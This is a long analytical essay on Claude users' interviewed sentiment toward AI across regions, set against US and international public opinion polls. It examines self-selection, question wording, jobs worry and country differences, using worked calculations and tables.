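A relationship between two measures can change with the level of comparison, as it did in Anthropic's data on Claude usage. Anthropic (2026) found in its January Economic Index report that Claude succeeded less often at tasks in countries where users' prompts required more education to understand. Across US states, Claude succeeded more often where prompts required more education, although this relationship was no longer significant after Anthropic controlled for other features of use.

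There is some evidence about individuals. Anthropic reports that concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest of thirteen predictors of overall sentiment. That makes the reversal in the invented regions unlikely, but the article doesn't give the size of the effect, and even the strongest predictor could be weak.

Claude also scored sentiment and identified concerns from the same transcript, which may explain some of the link between worry about jobs and sentiment. Someone who spends half the interview on layoffs produces a gloomier transcript than someone who talks about something else, even if the two feel much the same about AI.

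### How much of the gap could jobs worry explain?

We can calculate an upper limit without knowing the size of the effect. North America and Sub-Saharan Africa differ by 6.4 points in worry about jobs and by 10.3 points in the share of users who are not positive.

Suppose none of the interviewees who worried about jobs were positive. Worldwide, 22.3% worried about jobs and 33% were not positive, so the remaining 10.7% would come from the 77.7% who didn't mention jobs. About 14% of that group would not be positive, 86 points lower than among those who worried about jobs. If that difference were the same everywhere, 6.4 more worried people per hundred would add 5.5 who are not positive. Worry about jobs would then explain just over half of the 10.3-point gap.

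The real difference must be much smaller, because many people who worry about jobs are still positive about AI. If half of the worried people were not positive, compared with 28% of the others, worry about jobs would explain only 1.4 points of the gap.

These calculations are based on who mentioned jobs, and people who did may not have been equally afraid. If people in richer regions worried more intensely as well as more often, worry about jobs could explain more of why poorer regions are more positive. But interviewees in poorer regions raised fewer concerns of every kind, so the 6.4-point difference may be too large.

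In its economics analysis of the interviews, Anthropic looked at where worry about jobs comes from. Claude inferred people's occupations and whether they said AI was already replacing their role or soon would. Anthropic then compared these answers with each occupation's "observed exposure", the percentage of its tasks for which people use Claude. For each 10-point increase in exposure, the share of people who felt threatened was 1.3 points higher. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

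Users in some regions could worry less about jobs partly because they do less exposed work, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole 6.4-point gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa. At the rate above, exposure would have to differ by 49 points between the two regions, which seems unlikely among people who all use Claude. This comparison is rough, because a threat to one's own job is narrower than concern about jobs and the economy.

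Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that users in poorer countries feel safer in their jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, asked a random sample of Claude users direct questions. Among the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, those in lower-income countries were more concerned about losing their own jobs and about their colleagues losing theirs.

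Both results could be right. The survey asked everyone how likely they were to lose their job within a year, for any reason, whereas interviewees had to bring up AI and jobs themselves. Only 38% of respondents who thought they were likely to lose their job attributed this to AI. Users in poorer countries may therefore have less secure jobs and still blame AI less. The survey also left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, so its respondents probably used Claude more than the interviewees did.

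### Has AI not yet entered work there?

Many interviewees in poorer regions use Claude for work, so Anthropic's explanation makes more sense if it refers to their surroundings rather than their own jobs. A programmer in Lagos may use Claude every day without knowing anyone who has lost a job to AI.

In the interviews, 4% of people had seen economic displacement and another 14% expected it. If AI has had less visible effect on work in poorer regions, the share who have seen displacement should be lower there. Anthropic could test this by comparing the figures across regions, but the article gives them only for the whole sample.

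The economics analysis gives the explanation some support. People whose work AI had sped up most also felt most threatened, so fewer people should feel threatened in a region where AI has sped up less work. However, people whom AI had slowed down also felt among the most threatened, such as artists and writers who found it little help but feared it would take their customers.

But the Economic Index Survey found that users in high-income countries thought AI could do a smaller share of their work tasks, by about 10 percentage points. So AI seems, if anything, more relevant to the daily work of users in poorer countries.

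Users in poorer countries may also be more positive because of how they use Claude. Anthropic (2025) found that people in countries with less Claude use per person were more likely to hand over whole tasks than to work through them with Claude. In the 2026 survey, people who delegated more were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Delegation could therefore contribute to the gap, but this is only a guess until someone checks both patterns in the same data, because the first is between countries and the second is between individuals.

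### Who uses Claude in India?

Early adopters can explain the gap between regions only if they are more enthusiastic, or make up a larger share of users, in poorer regions. If they were equally common and equally enthusiastic everywhere, they would raise the share of positive users by a similar amount in every region.

Adoption does differ enormously. Anthropic measures it with a usage index:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude use}}{\text{country's share of working-age population}}$$

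An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as the size of its working-age population would suggest.

| Country | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Anthropic calculated these figures from August 2025 data, except for Australia's, which came from a February 2026 sample. The index counts conversations, so a few heavy users can raise it as much as many occasional ones.

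A country with 1% more GDP per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use per person. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's statement that GDP per person explains uneven adoption well. How steeply use rises with income is separate from how much of the variation income explains. Across US states, for example, use rises more steeply with income than it does across countries, but income explains less of the variation. The gap between countries doesn't seem to be closing, since Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the top 20 countries' share of use per head had risen from 45% to 48%.

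India has many Claude users, but adoption there is narrow. According to Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), the country accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st out of 116 countries in use per person of working age. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi accounted for 52% of Indian use. Software made up 45.2% of India's tasks, the highest share of any country, ahead of Vietnam (42.1%) and Egypt (39.2%).

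Indian users also devoted a larger share of their conversations to work (51.3%, compared with 46% worldwide) and a smaller share to personal matters (27.8%, compared with 34.7%). Anthropic estimates that Claude sped up their tasks by a factor of 15, compared with 12 worldwide. If the interviews were distributed across countries in the same way as Claude use, about 4,700 of the interviewees were Indian, and a large share of them probably worked in or near the software industry.

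Software engineers' work is highly exposed to AI, so these users should worry more about jobs than most. Consistent with this, 21.5% of interviewees in South Asia worried about jobs, the highest share among the seven more positive regions and almost the same as East Asia's. Yet South Asia was nearly 4 points more positive than East Asia, a difference that worry about jobs can't explain.

### Could keener users explain the gap?

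The two invented countries in the first section had identical opinions, but the one where fewer people used the chatbot produced the more positive sample. The same could happen with Claude if people start using it roughly in order of enthusiasm, with later users joining because a colleague recommended it or their employer expects it. A country where few people use Claude could then look more positive than one where many do, even if its public is less positive.

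A short formula shows how little this requires. Let $P$ be the positive share of a country's adults, and $k$ the number of times likelier a positive adult is than any other adult to end up as an interviewee. The positive share among interviewees, $s$, then satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

In India, the reported positive share was 70%, so the left side is 70/30, or 2.33. If positive adults were twice as likely as other adults to be interviewed, $P/(1-P)$ would be 1.17, and 54% of Indian adults would be positive. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $k$ and for the United Kingdom, where 63% of interviewees were positive.

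| How many times likelier positive adults are to be interviewed | Positive share of Indian adults | Positive share of British adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 44% | 36% |
| 5 | 32% | 25% |

If positive adults were twice as likely as other adults to be interviewed in Britain, and three times as likely in India, 46% of British adults and 44% of Indian adults would be positive, even though India's interviewees were 7 points more positive than Britain's. If this ratio, $k$, were only 1.37 times as large in India as in Britain, the two publics would be equally positive.

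For Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe, the most and least positive regions, the same calculation gives 1.73. Use per head can differ by a factor of ten or more between rich and poor countries, so differences in $k$ of this size are easy to believe.

However, nobody has measured $k$ in any country, and narrow use isn't necessarily enthusiastic. Anthropic describes India's adoption as largely an extension of its existing strengths in IT. A programmer who uses Claude because every competitor does, or a student who uses it mainly to finish an assignment, may not be keen on AI.

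Anthropic says early adopters in less developed countries tend to be technical users or people using Claude for education, while mature markets have more casual and personal use. These patterns of use don't show how people feel about AI. The evidence on use also isn't entirely consistent. The January report finds that work use is more common in richer countries, but the India brief cites it as finding that poorer countries lean towards work and coursework.

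### Age, occupation and income

The interview didn't ask about age, but Claude inferred career stage for about half of the interviewees. Anthropic found that people early in their careers were much more likely to worry about job displacement than senior workers were. If users in poorer regions are younger, their age should make them more worried about jobs. Being younger could still make them more positive in other ways, such as through the benefits of AI for learning. More than half of students had experienced these benefits, and coursework makes up a larger share of use in the poorest countries.

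Occupation is a more plausible explanation. Among entrepreneurs, small-business owners and others who work independently, 47% reported real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions. If users in poorer regions are more likely to work independently, they could be more positive about AI without any difference in culture.

Suppose 60% of employees and 85% of entrepreneurs are positive about AI in every region. A region where 20% of users are entrepreneurs would be 65% positive, and one where 60% are would be 75% positive. This 10-point gap is close to the real one between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa, but it arises in this example only because the two regions' occupations are extremely different.

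Personal income is harder to assess because users in a poor country may be well off by local standards. In the economics analysis, people in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, so lower-paid users did not consistently report larger gains. Anthropic ranked occupations using American wages, which are a poor guide to what an Indian programmer or a Kenyan teacher earns.

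### What Anthropic could test with data it already has

Anthropic could check the effect of occupation by giving every region the same mix of jobs. If $p_{rg}$ is the positive share of occupation group $g$ in region $r$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of all interviewees whose occupation is known, the adjusted positive share is

$$p_r^{*} = \sum_g w_g\,p_{rg}$$

In the example with employees and entrepreneurs, both regions would get the same adjusted share, and the gap would disappear. If the real gap stayed at 10 points after this adjustment, occupation could not explain it. The same method works for career stage, main hope and worry about jobs. With about 2,000 interviewees from Sub-Saharan Africa, Anthropic could use only a few broad groups, and it would have to leave out people who never mentioned their work.

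The early-adopter explanation can be tested using the dates when people opened their accounts. Anthropic already treated time on Claude.ai as a proxy for enthusiasm in the Economic Index Survey. If early adopters are keener, people who joined early should be more positive than later users in the same country. To compare India and Britain, it would be better to match users who joined when the two countries had similar use per head than users who joined on the same date, because someone who joined in 2025 may have been early in one country and late in the other.

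US states offer another test, since they share a federal government and, mostly, a language. Washington, D.C. had a usage index of 3.82 in August 2025, and some states had much lower ones. If narrow adoption makes users look more positive, interviewees in low-use states should be more positive than those in high-use states. With about 17,000 American interviewees split in half, Anthropic could detect a difference of about 1.5 points. Finding no difference would weaken the explanation but not rule it out, because use differs less between states than between India and Singapore.

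Anthropic could also compare the Claude usage of people who accepted the pop-up invitation with that of people who closed it. If the people who accepted had used Claude much more heavily in some countries than in others, differences in who agreed to be interviewed could explain part of the gap in positivity.

Combining interviews with account records raises privacy questions, although Anthropic told participants in December that it might do so in anonymised form. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says that it collects associated account data. Outside researchers might be able to run some of these tests too. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external institutions design studies of Claude usage through a tool that protects users' privacy, and it hopes to expand the programme.

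None of these data include adults who have never used Claude, so Anthropic can't use them to work out how much more likely adults who are positive about AI are to become interviewees. That would require asking a random sample of adults in each country how they feel about AI and whether they use Claude.

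## How do Claude users in the United States differ from the American public?

Claude users in the United States are much more positive about AI than Americans in general. They also mentioned jobs far less often than poll respondents, but most of that difference seems to come from how Anthropic asked.

The comparison is closest for the United States because Anthropic studied Claude users and the general public there at almost the same time. It interviewed users during one week in December 2025 and polled the public from 1 November to 11 December for the Anthropic Public Record. The interview figures are mostly for North America, which includes Canada, but this makes little difference. If about 17,000 of the region's 23,000 interviewees were American, and the others differed from them by 10 points on some question, the regional figure would be within 3 points of the American one.

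### What Anthropic asked the public

YouGov polled 51,993 members of its online panel, all aged 16 or over, for Anthropic (2026). It built a separate sample for each state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, usually aiming for about 1,000 people in each, and set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

The national margin of error is 0.6 points, but it accounts only for random sampling error. People sign up for YouGov's panel themselves, and quotas and weighting can't fully correct for that. In one poll of such volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

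Respondents marked which of the 20 harms on Anthropic's list concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second-lowest point ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried, which is a low bar. On this measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. Job loss was the most common worry in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa.

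Respondents also chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. The most popular were curing diseases (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%). If everyone had chosen at random, each hope would have received about 18%.

Only 9.4% of the Claude users interviewed worldwide had societal transformation, the category that includes curing disease, as their main hope. Claude recorded only one hope per person, and the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you", so this figure doesn't mean they cared less about cancer.

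### How positive is the American public?

Anthropic reported no overall rating of AI from the Public Record, so comparing sentiment requires other polls. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls that recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

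The other four are Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column leaves out people who gave a middle answer or no opinion.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Positive among those who took a side |
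|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% | 15% |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% | 19% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Will AI's impact on the US be positive or negative? | 39% | 35% | 18% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | not offered | 34% | 38% |

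By comparison, 65.5% of North American interviewees were positive. The gap with the American public is 56 points on Pew's question but about 31 on Quinnipiac's, so its size depends heavily on the wording. Pew's respondents had to be more excited than concerned to count as positive. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 35% of Americans were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

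Timing explains little of the gap with Pew, because Pew's figures were almost the same in June 2025, when 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. But the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

The polls and the interviews are compatible because so few Americans use Claude. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used a chatbot, but only 6% had ever used Claude. If 65.5% of those Claude users were positive, they would make up about 4% of all adults, which is less than even Pew's 9%.

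I used the formula applied earlier to India and Britain to calculate how strong self-selection would have to be to produce the whole gap. If 34% of the public is positive, positive adults would have to be 3.7 times as likely as other adults to become interviewees. If only 9% is, they would have to be 19 times as likely. A ratio of 3.7 is easy to believe, but 19 is harder to believe and suggests that part of the gap comes from the questions themselves.

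### Are the users different, or the questions?

Annenberg's results help to separate the two, because it reported them by how often people had used AI in the past month.

| AI use in the past month | Negative | Positive | Positive among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 9% | 14% |
| Up to a few times | 40% | 14% | 26% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 29% | 50% |

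Heavy users are much more positive than the public, but less positive than Claude's users. Among people who took a side, 32% of all adults and 50% of heavy users were positive, though the figure for heavy users has a margin of error of about 8 points. Among Claude's users, 65.5% were positive. The gap between heavy users and Claude's users is at least 15 points, and probably more, because Anthropic seems to have included people with neutral scores in its total.

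Some of the remaining gap could come from asking people about their own lives, as Anthropic's interviewer did by starting with each person's own wishes. Pew found that 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one, while 23% expected a positive impact on themselves and 31% a negative one. Among those who expected either a positive or a negative impact, the positive share was 29% for society and 43% for themselves.

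Claude users may also be more enthusiastic about AI than other heavy users are. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal life. Nearly two-thirds of these daily users described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, and they were less worried than the public about every harm on the list.

Demographic differences seem less important. Pew Research Center (2026) found that men were more likely than women to use Claude and less negative about AI, but men still expected AI to do society more harm than good. Age would tend to make users more negative, because adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do and are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

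### Why did 64% worry about jobs in the poll and 25% in the interviews?

In the Public Record, 64% of all respondents worried about job loss, as did 54% of those who used AI at work every day. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans raised a concern about jobs and the economy. Of the 39-point gap between the public and the interviewees, 10 points are between the public and daily users. The other 29 are between daily users, who were given a list, and Claude users, who answered in an open conversation.

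The format may not explain all 29 points. Claude users who volunteer for an interview are a different group from people who use AI daily at work, and they may have been less worried about jobs. If only 44% of the volunteers would have marked job loss on Anthropic's list, the difference in who answered would explain half of the total gap.

Annenberg's figures make such a large difference between users and the public less likely. Heavy users and people who never used AI were almost equally likely to expect a negative effect on jobs (57% and 58%), although 41% of non-users expected a very negative effect, compared with 26% of heavy users. However, this question was about employment in general, and people can expect layoffs without worrying about them.

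Answers to questions about AI and jobs depend heavily on wording, even when respondents choose from fixed answers. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, and in Pew's poll 71% expected fewer jobs within twenty. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The interview question instead tied concerns to the person's own vision, so someone who had just wished for help with a novel might not think of unemployment.

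### The same people, with and without a list

Besides reminding people of worries they already have, a list of fixed options can give them new ideas, as Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They combined an AI-led interview about migration with standard survey questions for 571 people in Germany, and found that groups with similar attitudes could have markedly different reasons for them. A fixed list would miss any of those reasons that the researchers hadn't thought of.

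Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) provides the clearest American test because it used both rating questions and open-ended questions with the same people. When asked to rate their concern, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Pew also asked the 57% who rated AI's risks as high to give the main reason in their own words, and 27% of them, or about 15% of all adults, mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections. Roughly a third of the 18% who rated AI's benefits as low gave the same reason, so at most about 21% of all adults mentioned it in either answer.

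The same people answered both questions, so differences between users and non-users can't explain a fall from 51% to somewhere between 15% and 21%. But the comparison overstates the effect of the format, because Pew asked only for the main reason, and someone could be very concerned about lost skills but more concerned about fraud.

The worries also ranked differently. Job loss came first on Anthropic's list, but according to New Space Economy (2025), only 9% of Pew's high-risk group named it, or about 5% of all adults. When Pew asked directly a year earlier, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce jobs. Americans may think job losses are likely without seeing them as AI's main danger, or they may find them too obvious to mention. Either way, the 25% in the interviews is not good evidence that Claude users are relaxed about jobs.

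### What happened when YouGov used an AI interviewer

YouGov's 1,184 AI-led interviews with American adults, held between 15 and 30 April 2026, provide a further check. The participants belonged to its consumer panel and chose to talk to the AI, so they don't represent the country, but YouGov did not recruit them through Claude. The AI first asked what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, suggesting they might think about their feelings, experiences, hopes or concerns. It then adapted its follow-ups, up to 12 questions.

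YouGov used AI to sort the conversations into 13 themes and score the sentiment of each out of 10. It gave the share of participants for the following themes.

| Theme | Participants who raised it | Sentiment out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 63% | 6.6 |
| Corporate responsibility and trust | 32% | 3.3 |
| Work and economic change | 29% | 3.3 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 21% | 3.2 |
| Long-term existential risk | 20% | 2.5 |
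| Governance and regulation | 19% | 3.8 |
| Health, science and wellbeing | 18% | 6.6 |
| Environment and local communities | 12% | 2.9 |

Only everyday use and health scored above 5, and the other 11 themes scored between 2.5 and 4.2. So talking to an AI interviewer doesn't automatically make Americans sound positive. These scores describe topics, not people, so they can't show what share of users were positive. Someone who loves using AI to write shopping lists but fears for their job would contribute to one high score and one low one.

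The share who raised work and the economy, 29%, is close to the 24.6% among North Americans in Anthropic's interviews. Together with the two figures from the Public Record, these percentages help roughly separate differences due to the question from differences due to who answered it.

| Group | Chose from a list | Talked to an AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans not recruited through Claude | 64% | 29% |
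| Frequent AI users | 54% (daily users at work) | 24.6% (Claude users in North America) |

The format makes a difference of 35 points in the first row and 29 in the second. The groups differ by 10 points with a list and 4 in conversation. On these figures, the format accounts for between 75% and 89% of the total gap, and the difference between the groups accounts for the rest.

The four groups differ in other ways, so these percentages are rough. YouGov's 29% is too high for a strict comparison because its theme included hopeful remarks about work as well as worries. Its opening prompt also invited people to address powerful companies, which may partly explain why 20% of its participants raised existential risk, compared with 6.7% of Claude interviewees worldwide, although YouGov's category was broader and included AI as a weapon. Still, these problems would have to be very large for the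 format to account for less than half of the job gap.

### Where users and the public agree

Educators stand out in both of Anthropic's studies. In the interviews, they were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average person to report having seen cognitive atrophy, which Anthropic presumes was in their students. In the Public Record, they were more worried about dependency than people in any other occupation except arts and design. The two results agree even though the first is about what educators had seen and the second is about what they feared.

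For most Americans, dependence on AI is still a worry about the future or about other people. In the Public Record, only about a fifth of those who worried about it would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Heavy dependence may therefore be more common among people who don't see it as a problem.

Unreliability was the most common concern in the Claude interviews, so using AI a lot evidently doesn't stop people from noticing its mistakes. The second most common theme in YouGov's interviews, after everyday use, was the accuracy and bias of information. Quinnipiac found that only 21% of Americans think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

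People are most hopeful about AI in medicine. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about where more Americans expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). Many Claude interviewees who wanted AI to transform society hoped for earlier cancer detection or new drugs, often because they had lost relatives or lived with illness themselves.

People who are enthusiastic about AI often support regulating it too. In the Public Record, 74% of people who used AI daily for both work and personal life wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. In Annenberg's poll, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who never used it.

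## Do general-population polls find the same pattern across countries?

General-population polls match Anthropic's interviews only broadly. In both, people in richer countries tend to worry more about AI. But the general public is much less positive than Claude's users, the gaps between countries are far wider in the polls, and some countries, including Brazil and the Philippines, don't fit the pattern.

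### What the pollsters asked

The table shortens the questions.

| Poll | When | Countries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February to June 2026 | 37 | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in this country over the next 20 years? Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? |
| Gallup | Published September 2026 | 37 | Are your feelings about AI positive or negative? Will AI improve your daily life? Will it be good for your country? |
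| Ipsos AI Monitor | Published June 2026 | 32 | Do products and services using AI make you excited? Nervous? Do they have more benefits than drawbacks? |
| International Social Survey Programme | Late 2022 to early 2026 | 29 | How worried are you that machines and AI will take over many human jobs within ten years? |

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew's results on 17 September. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the United States between February and May, with samples designed to represent each country's adults. It surveyed 3,488 Americans separately in June. In 2025, Pew interviewed people by phone in richer countries such as France and Japan, and face to face in most poorer ones, such as India, Kenya and Nigeria (Pew Research Center, 2025). It probably used similar methods in 2026.

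In its American questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew varied the order of the first two answers so that neither gained from its position. On jobs, people could choose fewer, more, not much difference, or not sure.

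Gallup published its results five days after Pew. Ipsos, which has run its AI Monitor poll for five years, mostly uses online panels, as YouGov does.

The International Social Survey Programme is a collaboration of research institutes that ask people in many countries the same questions. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed survey answers from about 42,000 adults, roughly 1,400 per country. They counted people as worried about jobs if they chose "very worried" or "somewhat worried" on a five-point scale. Some countries may have run the survey three years later than others, so differences between countries could partly reflect changes in opinion over time. In the United States, the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans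 think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*.

### Twelve countries side by side

The first column of figures shows Anthropic's positive share for the country, or for the region in brackets if one is given. The last column shows Ipsos' description of the country's part of the world.

| Country | Interviewees positive | Expect fewer jobs (Pew) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Worried about jobs (ISSP) | Ipsos, by region |
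|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 75.8% (Sub-Saharan Africa) | 26% | – | – | – |
| Mexico | 73.7% (Latin America) | 44% | – | – | more positive |
| Philippines | 71.7% (Southeast Asia) | – | – | 82% | more positive |
| Brazil | 71% | – | 52% | – | more positive |
| India | 70% | – | 19% (2025) | – | more positive |
| United States | 66% | 71% | 52% | 68% | more nervous |
| Greece | 66.0% (Southern and Eastern Europe) | 68% | – | near the top | more nervous |
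| South Korea | 65.5% (East Asia) | 76% | 16% (2025) | – | more positive |
| Canada | 65.5% (North America) | 61% | 50% | – | more nervous |
| France | 65% | 60% | – | – | more nervous |
| Australia | 64.5% (Oceania) | 76% | 53% | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 61% | – | – | more nervous |

Most of Pew's figures come from TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) and a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). The Mexican figure is from SinEmbargo's *Mexicanos ven en la IA una amenaza mayor para el empleo* (2026), and the two from 2025 are from Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The press tends to report the highest and lowest countries, so the table probably makes countries look more different than a full list would.

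Gallup's main results are counts of countries, so they have no column.

### How positive is the public?

The general public's answers to Pew's question about feelings toward AI were much less positive than those of Anthropic's interviewees. In the median country of the 37 polled, 37% of people were more concerned than excited and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot. Even in Israel, where excitement was more common than concern, only 29% were more excited than concerned. In Anthropic's interviews, the lowest share of positive interviewees in any region was 64%.

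Part of the reason is Pew's strict wording. Gallup's results are much more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more people had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. But Pew found that more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them, coincidentally also in 34 of 37 countries.

The two results are compatible because Gallup asked how people feel about AI, whereas Pew asked them to predict one of its effects. A person can like AI and still expect other people to lose their jobs because of it. The example below uses an invented country of 100 adults.

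| Overall feeling about AI | Adults | Of whom expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 12 |
| Mixed | 30 | 15 |
| Negative | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 51 |

Positive feelings lead by 10 points in this country, so it would be one of Gallup's 34. It would almost certainly be one of Pew's 34 too, because 51% expect fewer jobs. This requires only three in ten of the people who like AI to expect job losses.

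In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI told Gallup it would improve their daily lives, but most said it would be good for their country in only 18. Americans also told Pew they expected more benefit for themselves than for society, so this difference seems to be common across countries.

Those two results leave out adults who hadn't heard of AI, which overstates optimism in countries where awareness is low. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 55% of those expect it to improve their lives, Gallup would count a majority, but only 33% of all adults would have said so. Claude's users have all heard of AI, so Gallup's restricted group is more like them than a full sample would be, but less representative of the country.

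### Do the countries come in the same order?

General-population polls find roughly the same pattern if the pattern means a difference between richer and poorer countries. Across the nine countries in the table with a jobs figure from Pew, the correlation between that figure and Anthropic's positive share is about −0.87, so the interviewees were more positive where fewer people expected job losses. But this correlation depends entirely on Nigeria and Mexico. Among the other seven countries, which are richer, it is about +0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few countries. Six of the nine positive shares are also regional figures used in place of national ones.

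The polls therefore confirm the broad divide but can't confirm the order within the richer group, which is unsurprising because the interviewees in those seven countries differ by only 3 points.

Other sources describe the same divide. Pew found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. Diego-Rosell notes high worry in Western countries in Gallup's data. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited, on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The polling company Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India and Indonesia, in June 2026, and GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a growing gap between countries, with worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs especially acute in advanced economies.

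Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes a 2025 comparison in which India and Nigeria ranked highest both for trust in AI and for deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were low on both. The report also charts agreement with eight statements about AI in more than 30 countries, with Indonesia and China near the top and Japan near the bottom. These figures appear to come from an earlier round of the Ipsos Monitor, so they can't count as separate confirmation of it.

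Japan's position on that chart may also be misleading. The eight statements cover nervousness as well as excitement and trust, and Japanese respondents tended to agree less with all of them. Their low agreement with "AI makes me excited" may therefore not reflect pessimism, since they were also less likely to say that AI makes them nervous. They may be less inclined to agree with survey statements in general, or many may have no strong feelings about AI. Subtracting each country's nervous share from its excited share would remove much of the problem. Pew's question about feelings avoids it because people choose between the two emotions instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

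#### Brazil

Brazilian interviewees were more positive about AI than American ones, by 71% to 66%. But when Pew polled adults in general, 52% in each country were more concerned than excited. Among the countries that АПН lists, only Australia had a higher share, which places Brazil, a middle-income country, alongside the most worried rich ones.

Ipsos, by contrast, describes Latin America as relatively positive. Brazil may be less positive than its neighbours, as it was in the interviews. The difference could also come from the questions, or from who joins online panels in Brazil.

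#### South Korea

South Koreans and Australians are the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 76% each. South Koreans are also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54%. Yet in Pew's 2025 survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest figure Axios reports. Bautista and colleagues found South Koreans and Japanese more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

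Whether South Korea counts as optimistic therefore depends on the question. Someone can expect AI to replace workers because they think it works well. East Asian interviewees mentioned jobs about as often as interviewees worldwide did, so Anthropic's regional figures don't reflect how pessimistic the South Korean public is about employment.

#### The Philippines

The Philippines is the best evidence that people in poorer countries are not uniformly optimistic about AI. In the International Social Survey Programme, about 82% of Filipinos worried that AI would take over many jobs, compared with an average of about 60% across the 29 countries. Finland, one of the richest countries in the survey, had roughly the lowest share, at 43%. Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

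Pew got a quite different result in the Philippines, where more people were unsure what AI would do to jobs than expected it to reduce them. The same was true in Thailand. The two surveys' results needn't conflict, because people often worry about things they don't expect to happen. The survey programme also named the danger in its question and asked only how worried people were, which may have raised its figures because some people tend to go along with a question.

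The 29 countries are a poor test of the wider divide because only India, the Philippines and South Africa are clearly not high-income, and none of the 29 is in Latin America. One of those three countries is very worried, so low worry isn't universal in poorer countries, but one case doesn't show that they are usually worried.

#### Who is excited?

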